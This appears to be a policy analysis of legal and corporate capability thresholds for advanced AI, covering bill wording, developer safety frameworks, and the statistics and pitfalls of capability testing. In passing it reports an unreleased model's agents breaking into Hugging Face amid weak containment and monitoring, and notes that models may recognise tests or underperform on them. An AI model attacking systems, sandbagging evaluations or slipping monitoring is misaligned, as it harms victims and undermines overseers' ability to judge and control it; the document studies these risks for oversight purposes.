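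Under this approach, regulators don't have to measure human performance, and the rules stay focused on the newest systems. It suits extra duties, which should follow the leading models as they improve. It would work badly as a ban, because if regulators compared models only with those still on the market, each time they removed the most advanced models, the next best would become the most advanced and have to be removed too. The definition also sets no fixed level of danger, so a model that exceeded every human could fall outside it if it was far behind its rivals.

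The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a federal discussion draft from June 2026, uses human-relative terms only to help define AI in general. The definition includes software that solves tasks requiring "human-like" perception, cognition or planning, and systems "designed to think or act like a human". Congress had used this language in a 2018 defence law. It describes a kind of system rather than a level of skill, so a chess program could qualify even if it played badly.

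| Text | What it measures | Compared with | Breadth | Modification clause | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, introductory paragraph | Outperforming "significantly" | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No | None |
| Hardin's press release | Outperforming | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | No | None |
| S. 2938 | Matching or exceeding cognitive performance, plus autonomy and possible self-modification | "Human", unspecified | Most domains or tasks | Yes | Guides official research; no ban |
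| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Matching or exceeding cognitive performance, or ability to disempower humanity | "Human", unspecified | Broad range of domains or tasks | Yes | Proposed ban, with prison terms |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September (Orlando Advocate) | Exceeding cognitive performance, or ability to destroy or disempower humanity | "Human", unspecified | Most domains | Not in the release | Proposed ban, with prison terms |
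| California's SB 53 | Assistance with weapons | Experts, undefined | Four types of weapon | No | Published safety plans, civil penalties |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities of a general-purpose model | The most advanced models | No fixed list | No | Evaluation, risk reduction and reporting |

### What "easily modified" adds

The modification clause in S. 2938 and in Sanders and Casar's first summary extends the threshold to systems that could meet it after a small change. Without the clause, a developer could avoid the threshold by selling a model without one ability that customers could easily add. In S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal apply the clause to every part of their definition, including cognitive performance, while Aguirre applies it only to autonomy.

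The press release of 23 September doesn't include the clause. The sponsors may not have dropped it, since a short summary can leave out parts of a bill. If they did drop it, it would be much easier to get around the ban by deliberately weakening a model.

"Modified" could refer to several kinds of change:

- **Removing restrictions:** A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a user may later undo this with further training. The model had the ability all along, so a careful regulator would count it even without the clause.
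- **Adding tools:** A notes file or a calculator leaves the model itself unchanged. But S. 2938 defines an AI system as a "model, program, or tool", so a regulator could reasonably treat a model and the program around it as one system.
- **Further training:** Someone could train the model in the domains where it is weak. This might take a weekend or require another major research project.
- **More computation in use:** A customer could let the model reason for longer or run many attempts. Drafters who want to include this should mention it, because a developer could plausibly deny that it is a modification.

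"Easily" also needs a measure. A drafter could define a change as easy if it uses published methods and no more than, say, 1% of the computation used in the original training. The exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers could plan around it.

Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on who can modify it. If a company publishes the model's weights, anyone with the skill and enough hardware can retrain it. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, customers can make only the changes it allows. The same model might therefore exceed the threshold when released openly but not when offered as a restricted service.

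That would be reasonable in a ban on deployment. In a ban on development, however, the party most likely to modify the model is the developer, which has the weights, the training data and experienced engineers, and could easily make changes that no customer could. The clause would then cover many more models, including some that are a few weeks' work from the threshold.

A model can also become easier to modify after its release. If in 2028 researchers publish an easy way to add memory, a model from 2027 might cross the threshold although its developer has done nothing new. Punishing the developer for that would be unfair, so a law could judge the developer by the methods known at release. It could still let a regulator withdraw the model later, since leaving it in use could be unsafe.

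### Whether the wording is too vague for criminal law

Ganglani objects that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would jail researchers "for building something nobody can yet define". He overstates the problem, since the sponsors define superintelligence and he discusses their definition. But a definition may still be too vague to support a prison sentence.

US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine how someone would ordinarily commit a given crime and then decide, without clear guidance, whether that imaginary case was risky enough.

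The first test in Sanders and Casar's bill has some of the same weaknesses. A jury would have to decide which domains count, what "human" performance is in each, and how often a system must succeed. Two juries could therefore agree on every test result for identical systems and still reach opposite verdicts on their developers.

Supporters of a ban could reply that criminal law has always contained matters of degree. The Sherman Act makes it a crime to restrain trade, with prison terms of up to ten years, and courts have read this to mean unreasonable restraints. The Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to that law in *Nash v. United States* (1913). In *Johnson*, the court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws under which juries apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and a jury in a superintelligence case would be judging a real system.

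This reply works better for the system, which is real, than for the "human" it is compared with. That human is as imaginary as the ordinary crime in *Johnson* unless the law specifies a group of people and how to measure them.

Supporters can also point to the recklessness requirement. A person is usually reckless only if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustified risk, so an engineer who honestly and reasonably believed that a system was well below the threshold should not be liable. The Supreme Court has accepted that requiring a particular state of mind can make a law less vague, for example in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982).

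A recklessness standard protects people who are far from the threshold better than those near it. The leading developers know that any large training run might produce unexpected abilities. If nobody knows where the threshold is, a prosecutor could argue that almost any such run was a conscious risk, and a cautious lawyer would advise against starting one.

Ganglani describes enforcement as a forecasting problem, which even a precise threshold would not solve. Developers train a model before testing what it can do, so by the time they find out, they may already have committed the crime of developing superintelligence. A legislature could instead punish acts that developers can control, such as skipping a required test during training or continuing after a test showed that the system had crossed the threshold.

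The best reply to the vagueness objection is that Congress could set a general standard and instruct an agency to specify the domains, the comparison group, the success rate and the tests. US drug law works somewhat like this. Congress lets the attorney general add substances to the list of controlled drugs, and in *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court upheld a fast, temporary version of that power. A chemist can look up whether a compound is illegal. Sanders and Casar's Department of Artificial Intelligence, with its scientific advisers, could publish something similar for AI.

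This would work only if Congress explicitly gave the agency power to define the threshold. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer accept an agency's reading of an unclear law just because it is reasonable. If the agency interpreted "most domains" without that power, a court might replace its interpretation.

The tests would also have to exist before anyone could break the rule. If the ban took effect while the department was still hiring, the pause would cover most of the gap, because its limit of 10^25 operations is clear. But a company that trained a highly efficient model with less computation would avoid the pause and still be subject to the ban, with no official test to consult.

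Disguising a compound on a drug list doesn't make it legal, but a developer that knew the exact questions on an AI test could train a model to fail them. S. 2938 provides for classified testing, which makes this harder, but people can't be expected to obey a criminal rule that they aren't allowed to see. A department could do what exam boards do and publish the syllabus and pass mark but keep the questions secret until the exam.

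## Expert-relative thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Three leading developers already publish capability thresholds for their own models. Each developer sets thresholds in a few dangerous subjects and plans precautions for models that reach them, rather than asking whether a model exceeds humans in most domains.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has set two thresholds, High and Critical, since April 2025 for each of three domains, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it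 still used the Critical threshold to classify its Astra model in September.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and a few other risks, such as manipulation.

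| Domain | Developer and level | What a model must do | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | Give a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known threat | Brings a novice closer to expert level |
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production cycle without people | Takes an expert beyond existing expertise, or replaces the experts |
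| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a known type of weapon | Brings a novice closer to expert level |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, CB-2 | "Functionally substitute" for scarce specialists in developing a new weapon | Equals the best experts |
| Biology and chemistry | Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Effect |
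| Cyber | OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks" to larger cyber operations | Effect |
| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention" | Probably equals or exceeds top experts, though OpenAI names no human standard |
| Cyber | Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Effect |
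| AI research | OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as a strong "mid-career research engineer" would | Equals an expert |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Act as a "superhuman" research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Exceeds experts, or an effect |
| AI research | Anthropic | "Fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, or "double the rate of progress" | Equals experts, or an effect |
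| AI research | Google DeepMind | Automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost, or substantially accelerate progress | Equals experts, or an effect |

Superhuman performance appears only in OpenAI's Critical level for AI research, where OpenAI also offers a measurable effect as an alternative. Applying Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks doesn't require choosing which humans to compare a model with. But someone must forecast how many people would misuse the model and how much harm they would do, which is not much easier.

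Two of the developers use baselines fixed at a past year. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research to the output of OpenAI's researchers in 2024. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is what a team could do with AI models no better than those of 2023.

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this odd after the incidents of 2026, though he understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to warrant its own threshold.

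### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, distinguish weapons that people already know how to make from new ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a known weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. At this threshold, the model provides knowledge that experts already have.

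CB-2 concerns the development of new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Nobody has written down the design of such a weapon, so a model can't copy it from a textbook. CB-2 is therefore roughly the point where a model goes from reproducing expert knowledge to exceeding it.

Even so, a model can reach CB-2 by matching top human experts, without surpassing them. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of top universities. To develop a new weapon, this team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model reaches the threshold if it can take that specialist's place from the weapon's design through its use.

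This wording is much more precise than "human cognitive performance" in the Senate bills because it specifies who the people are, roughly how many exist, who helps them, which tools they have and what they must achieve.

It is still hard to apply. Examiners can mark questions about a known pathogen against published research, but they have no answer key for a weapon that doesn't exist, and nobody should build the weapon to check. A model might answer every question about existing pathogens as well as a specialist but propose only new designs that would fail. It could reach CB-1 but not CB-2, and an exam such as the Virology Capabilities Test might not reveal the difference. Specialists would have to judge the designs, and they could disagree.

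From CB-1 to CB-2, Anthropic's own response changes less than the danger does. For CB-1, it plans to keep its existing protections, including security against theft and software that blocks dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users. For CB-2, it would extend protections at least as strong to more uses and advise governments on detecting such weapons early. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing a model, but it won't commit to following those recommendations if its competitors don't.

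### How OpenAI reached "Critical" in cyber

OpenAI prepared for its High cyber level before any of its models had clearly reached it. The company tests hacking skill partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% on these exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High.

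In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High. It had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition, but it couldn't rule it out. It applied the safeguards for a High model as a precaution and released the model.

Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which it was still developing. It had reached this view the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments.

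By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could do what the Critical definition describes. Astra was the first model it placed at this level.

OpenAI slowed down considerably between the two announcements. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it describes several measures:

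- **Training:** It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold.
- **Security:** It required its strictest protections for all work on Astra, and much of that work stopped until staff could move it to a safer environment.
- **Monitoring:** It began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

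The largest run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring the model Critical, and restricted the most powerful hacking functions to a small group of testers. The framework's highest level therefore delayed some work but did not keep the model off the market.

Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard and decides when its safeguards meet it, so the halt lasts only as long as OpenAI thinks necessary.

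The attack on Hugging Face in July was a second cause of the slowdown. Axios reports that a different unreleased model carried it out. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical, its top level, so the agents broke into a real company before any model had received that classification. The attack depended on poor containment and monitoring as well as skill. OpenAI acknowledges that it had mainly monitored internal deployments and major training runs, and had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools.

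Before these events, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's clearer structure but questioned its thresholds, especially for cyber. The post also argued that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it doesn't state how certain the company must be that its safeguards work. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

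OpenAI's later conduct answers part of the criticism. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes safety cases, further pauses in training and the company's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company that treated its rules as publicity would probably not have accepted those delays. But outsiders still can't predict from the published thresholds which models OpenAI will hold back.

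### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly caused much of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

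Doubling the pace of progress without faster growth in computation requires more than doubling the pace of efficiency improvements. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which a developer triples both its computation and its algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, the developer would achieve two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If computation still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of efficiency improvements in one.

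In September 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's safety document, that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That month, Anthropic also published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. Claude's share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

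Both findings can be true because the index measures who leads the work, not how fast AI improves. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true speed-up could well be larger. But it would be smaller if Claude led mostly minor tasks that had never delayed anyone.

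Anthropic also warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. METR later found a large gap between the two in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and interviews with staff. The Indian Express gives the assessment's main figures in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

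| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 26% | Share of AI research that Claude led in August, by Anthropic's index |
| About 12 times | How much more productive staff believed they were with Anthropic's most capable internal model |
| 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |

The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be far too high. The third figure is closest to what Anthropic's threshold measures, and its confidence interval includes values above and below 2. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

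Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in August. The public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that pace, the company would make what was once two years of progress in about 371 days, compared with 365 days for a doubling.

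METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (6 November 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted findings, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

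Four days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. But the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had said with some uncertainty that the model did not meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible, because Anthropic was judging a single model in the card, and its overall rate of progress and expectations for future models in the filing. Its policy allows this, since the threshold applies if Anthropic does "observe or expect" a doubling.

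Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores measure finished models, so they reveal faster research only after it has happened. Anthropic admits in the filing that it has previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see the evidence for it, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner adds that Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

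Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR's findings in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them harder to check. But he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, increasing the risk that worries METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the evidence from the public, but a regulator bound by confidentiality could see it without passing it to rivals.

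Outside review has changed Anthropic's account before. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim in its February 2026 report that the risk was very low. In an updated review, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

Anthropic has continued development since it met the threshold. It is still working out what follows from meeting it and has promised further reports. Its policy for this stage includes ambitious security projects, close study of Claude's behaviour, and central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for threats from people and AI systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October, before the announcement, the company completed one of the planned safeguards, an automated system for finding ways around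 its own protections. Its target was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programme combined.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy made a stronger commitment, which was to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful developers will set the pace. That argument has some force against a voluntary pause, but much less against a law that binds every developer.

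### What a statute could borrow

A legislature could learn most from how the developers specify tasks and people, as Anthropic does in CB-2. With a separate threshold for each domain, it also would not need to average a model's scores across domains.

But these thresholds measure more than intelligence. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cyber only if it can work without human intervention, so a three-part ban that copied this wording into its intelligence axis would test for autonomy twice. A drafter should keep the description of the hacking task but leave the requirement to work without human intervention to the autonomy axis. CB-1 measures uplift, or how much a model helps its user, so it depends partly on who the user is.

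A doubled pace of research is a poor trigger for banning a particular system, because the pace depends on a company's staff, computing power and all of its models. When Anthropic declared on 10 November that its threshold had been met, it did not identify any existing model that met it, so a court would not have known which system was illegal. A law could instead use the pace of research to trigger a duty for the company, such as getting approval before its next large training run.

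The required pace would also need a common definition. OpenAI's Critical level requires developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, while Anthropic's threshold requires twice the usual rate of progress. A company progressing at three times its usual rate would be well above Anthropic's threshold but well below OpenAI's.

The first part of Anthropic's research threshold suits a ban on systems better, because it describes what a model can do. Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to replacing its entire research staff. The allowance of up to five times the human cost is also useful, since it would cover a model shortly before it became cheap enough to replace researchers on a large scale. But this threshold may come too late. If research can already move about twice as fast while people still lead most of it, progress could become very difficult to control before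 AI replaces all researchers.

A statute would also change developers' incentives. OpenAI could treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof because the consequence was extra safeguards, and Anthropic could announce that its threshold had been met and still keep its product on the market. If the same findings made a model illegal, each company would have a strong reason to conclude that its model fell just short. Much could then depend on a small choice of method, as an estimate of 1.97 shows. A company could truthfully report it as "less than 2", although METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

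For this reason, a developer should not decide whether its own model falls under a ban. METR's 11-week investigation shows that an outside body can examine internal data and reach its own conclusions, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish its findings. A regulator would need a legal right to see the evidence and to publish its verdict even when the details had to stay secret.

Developers would also have to give up their freedom to revise their thresholds. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Its August risk report listed changes since the previous report to its thresholds for AI research and new weapons. Frequent revision is sensible while a company is still learning what to measure, and some revisions may make a threshold stricter or clearer. But a criminal prohibition would not bind a company that could redefine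 the offence before its next model was ready.

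## Whether tests can show that a system is below the threshold

A regulator with its own tests and fixed thresholds would find it much easier to prove that a system has reached a threshold than that it hasn't. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a bank's software, it can do so, and no later failure changes that. If it finds nothing, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

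Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a system's success on a test sets a lower bound on what it can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the test has drawn out everything the system is capable of. They conclude that a failure alone is not strong evidence that the system lacks an ability.

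They allow a partial exception for misuse. To show that criminals couldn't use a model for an attack, testers only have to be better than the criminals at drawing out its abilities. Testers can have advantages that criminals lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. But they lose much of this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, and they may have no advantage over a hostile government to begin with.

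The exception doesn't cover a system that acts against its developer's wishes, because such a system might use abilities that testers hadn't found. A claim that a system lacks a capability is therefore easiest to defend when the danger is misuse by amateurs, and hardest when the danger is loss of control, the main concern of many people who want a ban.

### What 60 failures prove

Even an ideal test leaves some statistical doubt. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that would still produce n failures in a row at least 5% of the time:

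p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system fails 60 times in a row, the bound is about 5%. The last column of the table shows what a system at that bound could do with 50 more attempts.

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,400 | 0.2% | 10% |

Sixty failures in testing would not prove that a developer's system can't break into a certain kind of network. A system with that result could still give a hacker with 50 attempts a 92% chance of getting in. To show that this chance is at most 10%, testers would need about 28 failures for every attempt the hacker could make.

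The trials must also be independent. METR gives an agent six attempts at each task, so 60 attempts would cover only ten tasks. If the agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, repeating a task adds no information, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 5%.

The bound applies only to tasks like those in the sample, attempted with the same set-up. If all 60 exercises involve web servers, the failures are weak evidence about the system's ability to attack phones.

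A threshold at expert level is easier to test statistically, because the developer doesn't have to show that success is almost impossible. Suppose experts complete 60% of a set of tasks and a system completes 50 out of 100. The 95% upper bound on the system's success rate is about 58%, so the sample is just large enough to place the system below the experts. The conclusion is weakest in assuming that the system couldn't have done better under other conditions.

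### Two scores for the same model

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, show how much can depend on the set-up. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test) and published both sets of results on the same day in September 2026.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

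| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Higher spending doesn't explain the difference, since at maximum effort the Provider Adapter run cost $17,332 and the Standard run cost $26,098. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

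With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. A ban with its threshold at typical human performance on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore have covered Astra, or come very close to covering it, when tested with that harness, but exempted it when tested with the other.

The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' systems, and mixing results from the two harnesses can mislead. The Next Web reports that many outlets, including itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. But a regulator deciding whether Astra is legal needs to know what it can do in the set-up that helps it most.

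OpenAI had already found a similar gap in July. OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled by Sol's low scores, because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own harness, which kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations.

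OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate a score that seemed too low. Under a ban, it would have had a strong reason to leave the settings alone, so a regulator would itself have to look for the settings that produce the highest score.

### Gains after training

Barnett and Thiergart give an earlier example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker write data into the wrong part of a computer's memory. After another team built better software around it, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

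In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such gains on a common scale by estimating how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. If a technique makes a model as good as one trained with five times the computation, its "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, compared with before |
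|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and having a second program pick the best | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. With the first technique in the table, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on several benchmarks.

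Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow; a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Developers now build most of these techniques into their products, so a regulator's testers can no longer get an easy improvement by adding them. But outsiders can still discover such techniques cheaply after a model's release, so a test result that was correct at first may later become wrong.

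A model can also improve while someone is using it. Barnett and Thiergart note that a system with partial skill at each part of a dangerous task might learn the rest from examples and instructions in its input. Models may recognise tests or perform below their real ability on them, so even a careful test can produce a misleadingly low score.

### Test ceilings and faulty answer keys

A test must also contain enough tasks near the threshold. Before METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, only five of its 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more. An agent that tried each of the five once and failed them all could still, at 95% confidence, have a success rate of up to 45% on such tasks, and one that completed all five could have a rate as low as 55%. Neither result would have helped a regulator much in applying a ban that began at a 40-hour time horizon.

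FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, has a different limit. In its announcement of *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems, and describes the test as saturated, meaning that the model has reached the top of the scale. Epoch AI agrees that the test is saturated.

A system that saturates a test has clearly passed any threshold well within the test's range, but its score can't show whether it has passed a threshold higher than the test can measure. For example, if the best living mathematicians would also score close to 100% on Tier 4, the test can't show whether Astra is slightly worse than they are or far better.

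Mistakes in the answer key can make a system look weaker than it is. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Not every error changes which answer is correct, so the effect on scores was probably smaller than that figure suggests. But if the key were wrong for just 10% of the questions on a test, a perfect system would score about 90%, and a law with a 95% threshold would not cover it.

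Faulty answer keys also lower the scores of strong systems more than those of weak ones. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that gets 95% of the questions right loses about 9.5 points, while a group of people who get half of them right loses about 5. The system's measured lead is then about 40 points instead of 45.

Testers can look for mistakes in a test's answer key by re-examining questions on which several strong models give the same answer but the key gives a different one. An expert still has to decide which answer is correct, because models with similar training can make the same mistake. For the hardest questions, only a handful of people may be able to decide.

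### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI expanded its use of unsolved problems after its models reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Unsolved problems have no ceiling in the ordinary sense, but they also have no answer key.

OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it published attempts at ten research problems set by leading mathematicians, and acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After comments from experts, OpenAI thought at least five were likely to be right. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts rejected one proof the company had been confident in.

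On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model it had not yet made public. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Experts began finding problems almost immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the true share with errors is probably higher, since mathematicians had not had time to check most of the work.

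Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors that may be serious. The article also reports that the quality of the writing varies widely. One mathematician called some of the texts AI slop, while another found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than he expected.

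Poor writing can make a system's ability hard to test. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and would have binned it as a journal editor. A brilliant system that explains itself badly will seem to be below the threshold if examiners reject whatever they can't follow, but if they accept whatever seems plausible, a system that writes convincing nonsense will seem to be above it.

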